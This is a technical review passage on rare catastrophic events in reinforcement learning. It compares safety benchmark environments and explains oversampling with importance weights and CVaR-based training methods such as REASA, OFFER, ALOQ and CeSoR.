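The agent acts every half second, or sixty times per episode. It can hold its course, accelerate at 4 metres per second squared, brake at 6, or steer left or right. No single action changes lanes, so the agent must learn to do it with two turns. It observes its own acceleration and direction, but receives the lead car's relative position and speed 0.7 seconds late. By the time it can detect a hard brake, the gap has already begun to close. The agent therefore cannot rely on quick reactions and has to leave room in advance, without knowing whether the lead car will brake.

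The reward combines six weighted terms: staying behind the lead car (0.5), staying close to it (0.05), matching its speed (0.1), accelerating smoothly (0.5), staying in lane (1) and staying on the road (0.5). The researchers added a penalty of 5 for every time step in which the two cars overlap, because the original rewards had no explicit term for collisions.

The lead car makes twenty decisions per episode, so the probability of at least one hard brake is

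$$1 - 0.998^{20} \approx 0.039.$$

About 3.9% of episodes contain a hard brake, but how often the agent crashes also depends on how closely it follows the lead car. Ordinary braking can be dangerous too. Greenberg and colleagues show an episode in which a risk-neutral agent hits the lead car after a series of ordinary decelerations.

Episode length also affects rarity. The researchers began training with six-second episodes and gradually lengthened them to help their agents get started. In a six-second episode, the lead car makes four decisions, and there is only a 0.8% chance that it brakes hard. Shortening episodes to save computation therefore makes the hazard rarer per episode without changing its probability at each decision.

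### Other small driving simulators

Most small driving simulators have plenty of danger but no rare event. One example is *highway-env*, a collection of simple driving tasks. In its main task, the default road has four lanes and fifty other vehicles, and an episode lasts 40 seconds (Farama Foundation, *Highway*). The agent makes one decision per second, earns up to 0.4 points for speed and 0.1 for keeping right, and loses 1 point for a collision (Farama Foundation, *Getting Started*). A crash also ends the episode.

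An agent can earn at most 0.5 points per second before the simulator rescales the rewards, so the penalty for a crash equals two seconds of perfect driving. The loss of later rewards is the larger deterrent. A crash halfway through the episode forfeits up to 10 points of later reward, but a crash in the last second loses the agent little more than the penalty. A designer who wants crashes to be equally serious throughout the episode has to raise the penalty considerably.

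The other cars in highway-env follow a rule-based driving model, and the default settings include no sudden failures. How often an agent crashes depends mainly on its own driving and on the traffic density, which the experimenter can set. Drawing a much higher density in one episode out of 1,000 would add a rare context. In another highway-env task, which the Farama Foundation describes as an exercise in risk management, the agent overtakes on a two-way road with oncoming traffic.

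*MetaDrive* (2021) describes a simulator that generates its own roads. The program picks a random piece of road, such as a curve, roundabout or junction, chooses its dimensions, and attaches it to the map. If the new piece overlaps an existing road, the program tries another, and after too many failures it removes the previous piece. The agent senses its surroundings through a simulated laser scanner with a range of 50 metres.

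MetaDrive's safety task scatters traffic cones, barriers and broken-down vehicles along the road. Each time step in which the agent collides with a vehicle or an obstacle adds 1 to a separate cost, and the episode continues. The simulator returns this cost alongside the reward, so a researcher can count collisions without changing the reward. Collisions are frequent, and agents that learned by driving in the simulator still had average costs of 1.7 to 3.4 per episode on unseen maps.

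In one of MetaDrive's traffic modes, other vehicles stay still until the agent enters a trigger zone. A designer who wants a rarer danger could use this mode to send a car into the agent's path in a chosen fraction of episodes. The MetaDrive team left the systematic generation of near-accidents to future work, and the simulator's generated roads have no pedestrians or cyclists.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended an earlier suite of robot tasks called Safety Gym. Its robots include a racing car and a simple car with two separately driven wheels and a third that turns freely. In the task CarGoal1, the simple car drives to a series of goals across an area with eight randomly placed hazard zones (*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, 2026). The car can drive through a zone, but it incurs a cost of 1 while inside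 (*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Other tasks have pillars, fragile vases and moving objects.

These tasks use a *constrained* MDP, in which the agent earns as much as it can while keeping its average cost below a limit. If $J^R(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$, $J^C(\pi)$ its average total cost and $b$ the limit, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J^R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C(\pi) \le b.$$

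Ji and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 per episode. PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, incurred about 60 per episode in CarGoal1 and over 100 in the racing-car version, so these dangers are very frequent. The limit also lets a car spend 25 time steps per episode in a hazard, which few people would accept if the hazard were a real catastrophe.

Making the hazard rarer would not be enough to fix this, because the constraint limits average cost. A cost of 25 in every episode and a cost of 25,000 in one episode out of 1,000 have the same average, so both meet the same limit. If a designer counts each collapse on the two-route grid as a cost of 1, the short route has an average cost of 0.001, and only a limit below that would rule the route out. A constrained agent can therefore pass such a study and still regularly take the rare risk.

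Bullet-Safety-Gym, a similar suite, includes a task in which a car drives straight down a track as fast as a speed limit allows and incurs a cost for exceeding the limit or leaving the track. This danger involves little chance because the agent chooses its own speed.

### A faster suite without cars

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., June 2026) is a suite of eight safety tasks, none involving a car, that run entirely on a graphics processor. In three of the tasks, a robot moves around an area with hazards or boundaries. In the other five, it must walk below a speed limit, crouch under a low ceiling, keep certain feet off the ground, step around danger zones, or reach for a target with a two-part arm. Each task has three levels of difficulty.

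The dangers are frequent here too. Tomilin and colleagues also used a cost limit of 25 per episode, and at the easiest level an agent that ignored costs exceeded it in six of the eight tasks. Some costs are graded, as in the navigation task Point Goal, where the cost of entering a zone increases towards its centre. An agent that grazes the edge therefore gets a mild warning, but a rare catastrophe often comes without one. On the rotten bridge, the penalty is either zero or 1,000, so an agent learns nothing from nearly falling.

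CRAX matters for this subject mainly because of its speed. Tomilin and colleagues compared it with Safety-Gymnasium on three tasks the two suites share. On their hardware, Safety-Gymnasium ran between 3,000 and 20,000 simulated steps per second, while CRAX ran about 340,000 on one task and around a million on the other two. If a disaster occurs in one of every 1,000 episodes and each episode lasts 100 steps, it will occur about once every five seconds at 20,000 steps per second and about ten times a second at a million. Adding a rare hazard to a suite this fast looks like a promising way to study very small probabilities, although none of CRAX's eight tasks includes one.

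A fast simulator also makes it practical to repeat training runs. The researchers trained every method with twenty random seeds and checked how wide the 95% confidence intervals would have been with fewer. On average, the interval extended 40% of the mean in either direction with three seeds and 22% with five. In two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Dangers were frequent in these tasks, and agreement among three runs is likely to be even less reliable when a score depends on a few disasters.

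### The environments compared

| Environment | Source of danger | Probability or frequency | Cost | What the experimenter can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-route grid | Bridge that may be rotten | 0.001 per episode | 1,000 | Probability, penalty, length of detour |
| Lava world | Lava that has moved | Never in training, always in the test | Negative reward, and the episode ends | Position of the lava |
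| Island navigation | Water near the path | Depends on the agent's skill | Robot breaks, and the episode ends | Map, information about distance to water |
| Guarded Maze | Guard on the short path | 0.2 per episode | Exponential toll with mean 32 | Guard's probability, mean toll |
| Driving Game | Lead car brakes hard | 0.002 per decision, or 3.9% of episodes | 5 per time step of overlap | Probabilities of the lead car's actions |
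| highway-env | Other traffic | Depends on driving and density | 1, and the episode ends | Number of cars, density, lanes, penalty |
| MetaDrive safety task | Obstacles and traffic | Average cost of 1.7 to 3.4 per episode after training | 1 per time step of collision | Roads, obstacles, traffic |
| CarGoal1 | Eight hazard zones | Average cost of about 60 per episode if the agent ignores costs | 1 per time step inside | Number and type of hazards, cost limit |
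| CRAX Point Goal, easiest level | Twelve hazard zones | Average cost above 25 per episode if the agent ignores costs | Increases towards the centre of the zone | Number and type of hazards, cost limit |

Only the two-route grid and the Driving Game have a specific hazard that is absent from at least 95% of episodes in both training and testing. Among the published designs, the Driving Game is the best starting point for studying rare events. The Guarded Maze is better suited to studying attitudes to risk, because an agent meets the guard often enough to learn the odds.

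### Faults to check for before training

Designers often make the danger so frequent that a standard agent soon learns to handle it without any special method. They can catch this early by calculating the expected number of hazards per training batch. A batch of 400 full-length episodes contains on average about sixteen hard brakes in the Driving Game but only 0.4 rotten bridges on the two-route grid, even if the agent always takes the short route. Greenberg and colleagues also built a simulated computing service in which a surge of requests arrives once in 72 episodes on average, so a batch of 400 still contains five or six surges. If an agent meets the hazard in nearly every batch, the experiment may show its attitude to risk, but it hardly tests how the agent handles rare events.

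If the agent can memorise the layout, it will have few accidents in training and many on new maps. The MetaDrive team saw this when they trained agents on only a few maps. *SafeDreamer* (2023) reports an agent that reached its destination in every MetaDrive test, but the agent had trained on the same road, with only the positions of other vehicles changing. The result is sound for that road but is weak evidence about others. One quick check is to remove the hazards from the agent's observation. If it still avoids them on the training map, it has memorised their positions. A fixed map can be acceptable, as in the Guarded Maze, which tests whether an agent will accept a longer path to avoid a toll.

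A penalty can also be so small that removing the hazard would not change the best policy. On a small grid, the designer can check for this before training any agent by using dynamic programming to find the best policy with and without the hazard. The comparison must use the same measure of success as the study, because the penalty on the two-route grid is too small to change a risk-neutral agent's choice but large enough to change that of a CVaR agent with a 5% tail. Similarly, a cost limit can be too loose to affect behavior. At the easiest level of CRAX's crouching task and its task of stepping around danger zones, even the agent that ignored costs stayed within the limit, so those tasks could not show at that level whether a method respects it.

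Sometimes the safe route is also the shortest. If the designer moved the rotten bridge to the long side of the ring, every competent agent would avoid it, even one trained without the hazard. To detect this problem, a researcher can train one agent with the hazard switched off and test it with the hazard switched on. If it has no more disasters than an agent that trained with the hazard, the environment doesn't require caution. Milder versions of the problem are easy to miss. Tomilin and colleagues plotted one episode of Point Goal in which an agent that ignored hazards reached 33 goals, while one that went around most of the hazards reached 31. When caution reduces reward so little, researchers can't use the task to measure how much reward an agent would give up for safety.

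The opposite problem is an environment where doing nothing is the safest choice, so the agent avoids disasters but reaches no goals. In a Safety-Gymnasium task where a four-legged robot walks to goals, two methods had zero cost and zero reward to two decimal places. Greenberg's maze can also encourage inaction, because never reaching the goal gives a fixed score of −32. A designer can reduce this problem by continuing to penalize steps until the episode ends, so that waiting scores far worse than taking the detour. On the two-route grid, an agent that waits out all 100 steps scores −100, and one that takes the long route always scores 38.

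## Train by making the rare event happen more often

An agent that always takes the short route in the two-route example meets about one disaster per 1,000 episodes. In a simulator, the experimenter can make the bridge rotten in half of the episodes. This technique, called *oversampling*, gives the agent plenty of disasters to learn from, but the experimenter has to correct for their higher frequency.

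### How the correction works

The usual correction is importance sampling. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability of an outcome $x$, and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered simulator. The *importance weight* is $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$. Multiplying each result $f(x)$ by its weight gives the right average, because the sampling probabilities cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[w(x)f(x)] = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p}[f(x)].$$

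If the experimenter raises the chance of a rotten bridge from 0.001 to 0.5, an episode with a rotten bridge has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, and one with a sound bridge has a weight of $0.999/0.5 = 1.998$. The penalty for a collapse is 1,000, so a collapse counts as 2 in the average and a safe crossing counts as 0.

| Short route | Ordinary sampling | Oversampling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of collapse | 0.001 | 0.5 |
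| Cost of a collapse after weighting | 1,000 | 2 |
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the cost | 999 | 1 |
| Typical error after 400 episodes | 1.6 | 0.05 |

The average is the same, but the variance is about a thousand times smaller. Ordinary sampling would need about 400,000 episodes to give an equally precise estimate.

The gain depends on which quantity the weights multiply. On the ring-shaped grid, the full return on the short route is 46 if the bridge holds and −954 if it collapses. Weighting those returns gives 91.9 and −1.9. Their average is still 45, but their variance is about 2,200, which is higher than without oversampling. The variance rises because the weights turn a constant, the 46 points that the agent earns in every ordinary episode, into noise. Subtracting 46 from every return before weighting, and adding it back to the average, restores the thousandfold gain.

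### A better estimate, the same preference

After oversampling, the estimated cost of the short route is close to 1, while the detour costs 8, so a risk-neutral agent still takes the short route. It may have taken this route before because it had never seen a collapse, but it now has an accurate estimate of the risk. Dong and colleagues also used oversampling with weights, and training for average reward still made their language models more dangerous.

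A CVaR agent with a 5% tail can use the same data to reach a different decision. From a batch of 400 oversampled episodes, it typically estimates the average loss in the worst 5% of cases at between 19 and 21, close to the true value of 20. Without oversampling, the estimate was 0, 50, or 100 or more. The agent now has good reason to take the detour.

If the experimenter forgets the weights, the short route appears to carry an expected penalty of 500, and even a risk-neutral agent takes the detour. It would do the same at any sampling rate above 0.8%. The agent has learned the best policy for a world in which half the bridges are rotten, which can be mistaken for caution.

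### Adapting the sampling rate

The best sampling rate can differ from state to state, and the experimenter seldom knows it in advance. Frank and colleagues developed REASA (rare events adaptive stochastic approximation), an algorithm that adjusts the rate as it learns. REASA estimates the value $V(s)$ of each state under a fixed policy, but doesn't improve the policy. It uses temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves $V(s)$ after each step towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state.

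The algorithm works as follows, where $\varepsilon(s)$ is the true probability of the event and $\hat\varepsilon(s)$ the sampling rate.

1. Set $\hat\varepsilon(s)$ to one half in every state.
2. At each step, let the simulator trigger the event with probability $\hat\varepsilon(s)$.
3. Compute the weight, which is $\varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon$ if the event happened and $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon)$ if it did not.
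4. Move $V(s)$ towards $w\,(r + \gamma V(s'))$, where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state.
5. Update two running averages: $T(s)$, the contribution of rare events to the state's value, and $U(s)$, the contribution of everything else.
6. Set the new sampling rate to $|T(s)|/(|T(s)|+|U(s)|)$, but keep it between a small floor $\delta$ and $1-\delta$.

If rare events account for 30% of the combined size of the two contributions, the simulator triggers them 30% of the time. The limits in the last step keep both kinds of transition occurring. The paper's formula for the weight in REASA uses the current state, but the derivation requires the next state.

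Frank and colleagues first tested REASA on randomly generated MDPs with ten normal states, one rare state and $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The rare event gave a reward of about 10,000 points, compared with about 1 point for a normal step, because the rival algorithm, ASA, could handle only positive rewards. ASA, as mentioned earlier, needs full control of the transition probabilities, but REASA's learning curve was almost indistinguishable from ASA's over 70 runs. Both did better than ordinary TD learning, even though each "step" in the TD results contained 2,300 real steps, enough for a 90% chance of at least one rare event.

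The other test was the network task, in which nine telecommunications links join ten cities in a tree, so a single failure splits the network. At one failure per link every 1,460 days, the daily probability of at least one failure is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1460}\right)^9 \approx 0.00615.$$

The paper prints 0.00896, which would be correct if each link failed once in 1,000 days. REASA's sampling rate settled at 0.155, about 25 times the true probability, as if each link failed every 54 days. Its estimates converged quickly, while those of ordinary TD learning were noisy and converged slowly. The two methods reached the same value on longer runs, so the misprint probably did not affect the comparison.

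In the network experiment, Frank and colleagues evaluated one simple policy, which builds a tree and adds capacity when a link is 90% full. They did not train an agent to build spare links, so their results show that oversampling gives faster and steadier estimates, but not that it produces safer behavior.

### Letting the algorithm find the event

REASA requires the experimenter to know what the rare event is and to have a setting that controls it. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) removes the first requirement. It trains a policy by *policy gradient*, which uses sampled episodes to estimate how small changes to the policy's parameters would affect the average return. It alternates between improving the policy with importance-weighted episodes and changing the sampling distribution to make the gradient estimate less variable.

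The main test was mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times larger. These episodes account for roughly 90% of the average penalty if they last as long as normal ones. The baseline made the same policy updates without changing the sampling. Over 48 runs, it learned to handle normal episodes but barely reduced the average penalty. OFFER learned to sample the rare event about 80% of the time when the agent could see the event, and about 90% when it could not. In both cases, its average penalty was far lower than the baseline's, although it learned normal episodes more slowly at first. OFFER also solved a robot-arm task with an occasional nearby wall, which the baseline could not solve.

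*Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2016) introduces ALOQ, a method for simulations so slow that even a few thousand episodes are too many. ALOQ fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the return for any combination of policy and context and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It uses the model to pick a promising policy, then uses Bayesian quadrature to pick the context whose simulation would most reduce uncertainty about that policy's average return. It needs no importance weights because it averages the model's predictions using the true probabilities of the contexts.

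In one test, a three-jointed robot arm had to reach a target, but some positions of the first joint carried a 5% chance of breaking it. The median expected cost over 20 runs was 7.7 for ALOQ, 94.5 for the policy-gradient method Reinforce and 148 for TRPO, a more advanced policy-gradient method. On a similar task where a wall might be nearby, the costs were 8.9, 32.3 and 28.3. Reinforce and TRPO solved both tasks without the rare event, but were still stuck after 10,000 simulator calls when it was included. ALOQ also found a gait for a six-legged robot with possible leg damage, which worked on the real robot. Its main limitation is that it can search only small policies, and its computation grows with the cube of the number of simulations.

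Fingerprint policy optimisation, which Paul and colleagues published in 2019, extends the approach to neural networks with thousands of parameters. In each round, it chooses the sampling distribution that it predicts will produce the best policy after the next update. It bases this prediction on a "fingerprint", a short summary of the current policy such as the average and spread of the states it visits. The updates use no importance weights, but the method scores each new policy using the true probabilities of the contexts, and these scores guide its later choices. On the two-route grid, a sampling distribution that taught an agent to take the detour would lead to a poor score, so the method would learn to avoid that distribution.

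Paul and colleagues tested it on the cliff, running-robot and four-legged-robot tasks described earlier. The table gives median returns from ten training runs.

| Training method | Cliff | Running robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True frequencies | −136 | 1,071 | −1,669 |
| All contexts, weighted by true probability | Not run | 2,796 | 273 |
| Random sampling distribution each round | 359 | 2,133 | 576 |
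| Fingerprint policy optimisation | 442 | 5,464 | 674 |

OFFER scored only 1,097 on the running robot. Running every context and weighting each one correctly also did worse than the uncorrected updates of fingerprint policy optimisation, which suggests that the most accurate gradient is not always the best for learning. On the four-legged robot, choosing the rate carefully mattered less. Any fixed chance of damage from 30% to 70% eventually worked just as well, though more slowly at first. The robot should probably stay below the dangerous speed whether the chance of damage is 5% or 50%, so training with the wrong odds did little harm.

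More recently, He, Tian and colleagues trained a model to predict when a robot's current policy will fail (*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, 2026). They collected more training data from the scenarios it rated as risky, then resampled those data in proportion to their importance weights. The failure rate of a simulated walking robot fell from 3.58 to 1.47 in 10,000. Much of that drop came from adjusting when the robot switches from its original policy to the retrained one.

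The switch was included because training on risky scenarios can weaken performance in ordinary ones. On LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the original policy failed in 1.87% of episodes and the retrained policy alone failed in 2.13%. Using the retrained policy only when the predicted risk was high enough reduced failures to 1.40%. In driving, *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) chooses scenarios partly by how much the agent can learn from them. It reports a crash rate of 11.8% in deliberately difficult traffic, compared with 16.0% for a simpler form of adversarial training.

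### When the frequency cannot change

*Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet, Fontbonne et al., 2021) studies learning without control over how often the rare event occurs. The agent meets one potential partner at a time. A fraction $p$ of the partners are willing to cooperate, and the rest always give zero points. Cooperating with a willing partner earns up to 50 points and ends the episode.

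One experiment compared PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method. CMA-ES generates a group of fourteen slightly different policies, scores each on one episode, and bases the next group on those that scored best. When every partner was willing, CMA-ES scored a median of 47.6, while PPO scored 47.0 with a large network and 45.6 with a small one. When only one partner in ten was willing, CMA-ES averaged 46.2, but PPO fell to 35.7 with the large network and 24.9 with the small one.

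Part of the explanation is that most of PPO's data contained no reward. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that when all reward comes from an event of probability $\varepsilon$, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient from a single sample is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This limit is 0.32 for an event with probability 0.1 and 0.03 for one with probability 0.001. Averaging over $n$ independent samples raises the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so a 1-in-1,000 event needs at least about 1,000 samples before the signal is as large as the noise.

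The experiment by Ecoffet and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that rarity doesn't affect evolutionary search. They lengthened the episodes as willing partners became rarer, allowing up to 1,000 meetings instead of 100, so an episode still offered up to about 100 willing partners on average. The two-route grid has no such adjustment. Even if all fourteen policies take the short route, a generation has only a 1.4% chance of including a collapse. Without one, evolution would favor the short route, as would any other method that had seen no disaster. The rare event in their study was also an opportunity rather than a catastrophe.

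### Sampling disasters before deployment

*Online Learning 2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes Jessica Taylor's idea for learning from disasters in a safe exploration phase. The setting is a *bandit* problem, in which a learner chooses among options, called arms, by trying them out. Here, each arm is a ready-made policy. The learner can try dangerous arms during exploration because the consequences are simulated or only reviewed by people. It must then choose one arm to deploy.

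Each arm earns a reward of at most $b$, minus its risk of catastrophe divided by a tiny risk tolerance $\tau$. If the learner samples situations at their true frequency, a single observation can be as low as $-1/\tau$, and the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to

$$\left(b + \frac{1}{\tau}\right)^2.$$

Taylor's alternative is to sample from a guess about where each arm's catastrophes lie. The guess needs only what the post calls a grain of truth, meaning that it gives every situation at least $1/a$ of the probability it has in the correct distribution of catastrophes. The learner weights the observed risks to correct for the sampling, and caps each penalty at $a(b+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the shortfall in payoff it can tolerate. The number of samples then grows in proportion to

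$$\left(b + a(b+\rho)\right)^2.$$

The cap is harmless because the problem assumes that at least one arm is perfectly safe. Once an arm's average penalty exceeds any reward it could earn, the learner can reject it without knowing exactly how bad it is. With $b = 1$, $\tau = 10^{-6}$, $a = 100$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the second expression is about 80 million times smaller than the first. According to a reply in the discussion under *Online Learning 2*, the squared dependence on $a$ is almost certainly unnecessary.

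The post acknowledges that a suitable guess may be very hard to find for every arm and situation, and that the true distribution of situations may be unknown. Its sequel, *Online Learning 3*, considers an adversarial setting in which the learner must decide when to use exploration steps to check for catastrophes.

### If the assumed probability is wrong

The numerator of an importance weight is the event's true probability, so the weight is wrong if the experimenter's estimate of that probability is wrong. If the experimenter believes that the bridge collapses with probability $\varepsilon'$, the estimated cost of the short route converges to $1{,}000\,\varepsilon'$, and running more episodes doesn't correct the error. A risk-neutral agent still takes the short route unless $\varepsilon'$ is above 0.008, eight times the true value. A CVaR agent with a 5% tail is more sensitive to underestimates,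 and wrongly takes the short route if $\varepsilon'$ is below 0.0004, less than half the true value.

Estimating a probability of 0.001 to within about 10% takes around 100 observed events, or 100,000 real episodes. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) points out that even SHRP2, a large study of everyday driving, recorded only hundreds of crashes. That may be enough to estimate an overall crash rate, but the estimated rate for a type of crash recorded only four times would have a typical error of about 50%.

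In the ALOQ study, Paul and colleagues tried a version of the arm task in which too much torque could break a joint and the friction in the joints was unknown. They had to estimate the probabilities of different friction values from trial runs, and they trained a policy across the plausible ones. It performed very badly in 0.2% of test cases, compared with 4.2% for a policy trained on only the most likely value. Allowing for uncertainty clearly helped, but the test cases came from the same estimated distribution, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if that distribution is wrong.

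### If the simulator cannot produce the event

Oversampling cannot reveal a disaster that the simulator never generates. Suppose half of all collapses are due to rot and half to floods, but the simulator includes only rot. The estimated cost of the short route will converge to 0.5 instead of 1 and will look very precise. He et al. similarly note that their resampling step can change how often the agent trains on a scenario but cannot supply one that was never collected.

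The algorithm may also never find the event, even if the simulator can produce it. Methods that use past failures to learn where to sample have little information until a failure occurs. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) addresses this cold start by searching for the rare region first and refining the sampling distribution only once there is a meaningful signal. REASA avoids the problem by triggering the event half the time from the start, which is possible only because the experimenter has already identified the event.

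Without a simulator, the learner would have to cause real disasters to learn from them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* shows that, in general, such a learner must either keep consulting a mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a learner that has no mentor but can abstain from acting.

### If the weights grow too large

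Oversampling disasters gives them small weights, but it can make ordinary outcomes scarce and give them very large weights. The problem grows quickly when the event can happen at every step, because an episode's weight is the product of its steps' weights. On the windy cliff, an agent walking along the edge survives its nineteen exposed moves about 91% of the time. If the chance of a gust is raised from 0.005 to 0.5, the agent survives only one episode in 524,288, and that episode has a weight of about 480,000. A run of 10,000 episodes will almost certainly contain no successful crossing. Raising the chance to 0.05 works much better, because the agent survives 38% of episodes, each with a weight of about 2.4, and the other 62% still provide plenty of falls.

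A common check is the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which equals the number of episodes when all weights are equal and falls as a few weights grow much larger than the rest. He et al. tested a real robot arm in 50 weighted trials and estimated a failure rate of 3.7%, compared with 11.2% for the original policy. The effective sample size was only 12.44, so both figures are imprecise. The effective sample size can also understate an estimate's precision. When half the bridges are rotten, 400 episodes on the short route have an effective sample size of only about 200, but they estimate the collapse cost far more precisely than ordinary sampling does.

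When outcomes are continuous, the variance can even be infinite. In the Guarded Maze, this would happen if an experimenter sampled the tolls from an exponential distribution with a mean of 16 or less, instead of the true 32. The experimenter would see large tolls too rarely, and their weights would grow too fast for the estimated toll to have a finite variance. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* restricts the sampling distribution to prevent this, but warns that a finite variance does not guarantee stable results on a fixed budget. Capping the weights also limits the variance, but it usually biases the estimate. Taylor's cap avoids misleading the learner only because one of the arms is perfectly safe.

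## Train for the worst outcomes instead of the average

Oversampling gives an agent on the two-route grid an accurate estimate of the risk, but an agent that maximizes its average return still takes the short route. To make it take the detour, the experimenter has to change what it maximizes, usually to CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes.

### The CVaR policy gradient

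An ordinary policy gradient makes actions more likely if they appear in episodes with high returns. The CVaR version works from the bottom of each batch:

1. Run $N$ episodes with the current policy.
2. Find $\hat q$, the highest return among the worst fraction $\alpha$.
3. Discard every episode with a return above $\hat q$.
4. For each remaining episode $i$, compute the shortfall $R_i - \hat q$, which is zero or negative.
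5. Adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the actions in those episodes less likely, in proportion to the shortfall.

The formula for the last step follows from another way of writing CVaR, given by Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_y \left\{ y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-R)^+\big] \right\}.$$

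Here $(x)^+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The best $y$ is the value at risk, $q$. A small change in the policy also shifts $q$, but $q$ already maximizes the expression, so a slight shift has almost no effect and the gradient can treat $q$ as fixed. What remains is the effect of $\theta$ on the probability of each episode. That probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on $\theta$. Differentiating gives

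$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q}(R_i-\hat q)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}),$$

where $s_{i,t}$ and $a_{i,t}$ are the state and action at step $t$ of episode $i$. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor published this estimator in 2015.

On the ring-shaped grid, the short route returns 46 if the bridge holds and −954 if it collapses, and the long route returns 38. Suppose an agent takes each route half the time, in batches of 400 with $\alpha$ at 5%. If no bridge collapses, the twenty worst episodes are all long-route episodes that return 38. Their shortfall is zero, so the agent learns nothing. About 18% of batches contain a collapse, which has a shortfall of −992, and the agent learns to avoid the short route only from these batches.

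### Wasted data and blindness to success

The estimator discards most of the agent's episodes. From a batch of 400, it uses 20 when $\alpha$ is 5% and 4 when $\alpha$ is 1%. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the worst fraction $\alpha$ would reduce the variance of the gradient to at most $\alpha$ times its usual value. In practice, experimenters can only approximate this sampling.

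The discarded episodes also include those from which the agent could learn what works. Mead and colleagues point out that the estimator ignores a high-return episode whether the return came from good luck or good decisions. Greenberg and colleagues named this problem *blindness to success*.

They observed it in the Guarded Maze, where a short path risks a toll and a long path avoids it. Early in training, about 70% of episodes reached the goal by the short path and 10% by the long one. The standard CVaR agent learned to avoid the short path, and by about the fifteenth batch it took the long path in up to half of its episodes. None of those episodes fell in the worst 5%, so the agent never learned that the long path was good. By then, in most of its worst episodes, it wandered until time ran out and received a fixed score of −32.

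Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a *$\beta$-tail barrier* if the worst fraction $\beta$ of its returns are all equal. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the episodes that the estimator keeps usually all have the same return, so every shortfall is zero and the gradient vanishes. In the maze, the barrier grew to cover as many as 90% of episodes.

The probability that at least one of the next $n$ batches gets past the barrier is at most

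$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With $N = 400$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the exponent is −32, so the chance of escape within a million batches is less than 1 in 10 million. Larger batches make escape less likely because $\hat q$ is less likely to rise above the barrier by chance. The bound is of little use when the barrier is narrow. With $\beta = 0.10$ and the other values unchanged, it is far above 1.

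Mead and colleagues removed the maze's limit on step penalties, which had kept the penalty for wandering low. Agents trained with the standard CVaR gradient still failed to reach the goal in all six runs, so the limit alone does not explain the failure.

### CeSoR

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, *CeSoR* (cross-entropy soft risk), is based on the observation that returns vary with both the conditions the agent meets and the actions it takes. A cautious agent should practice under bad conditions but still learn from its best actions.

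The "soft risk" part starts training with the average return and tightens the objective gradually. At step $m$ of $M$, the agent trains on the worst fraction

$$\alpha' = \max\!\left(\alpha,\; 1-(1-\alpha)\frac{m}{0.8M}\right),$$

which falls steadily from 1 and reaches $\alpha$ after 80% of training. Early on, the estimator therefore keeps nearly every episode, including the successful ones.

The other part is a sampler that learns which contexts are hard. In most of the experiments, it draws 20% of each batch from the true distribution of contexts and 80% from an altered one. After each batch, it uses importance weights to refit the altered distribution to the contexts from roughly the worst fifth of episodes. In the maze, it sets the guard's probability and the mean toll to their weighted averages in those episodes. Continuing to draw from the true distribution lets the sampler detect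 if a different context becomes dangerous as the agent improves.

All the experiments used batches of 400 episodes. In the maze, agents trained for 250 steps with $\alpha$ at 5%. Greenberg and colleagues also tested QR-DQN, an algorithm that learns the distribution of returns for each action, to see whether the problem was specific to policy gradients.

| Agent in the Guarded Maze | Average return | Average of worst 5% |
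|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Risk-neutral QR-DQN | 3 | −73 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| QR-DQN trained for CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

CeSoR took the long path, giving up 2 points on average to avoid the tolls. Neither of its parts worked alone. With only the sampler, the agent overlooked successful episodes, just as the standard CVaR agent did. With only the gradual schedule, it saw successful long-path episodes but learned to favor the short path, and it had stopped trying the long one by the time the objective tightened.

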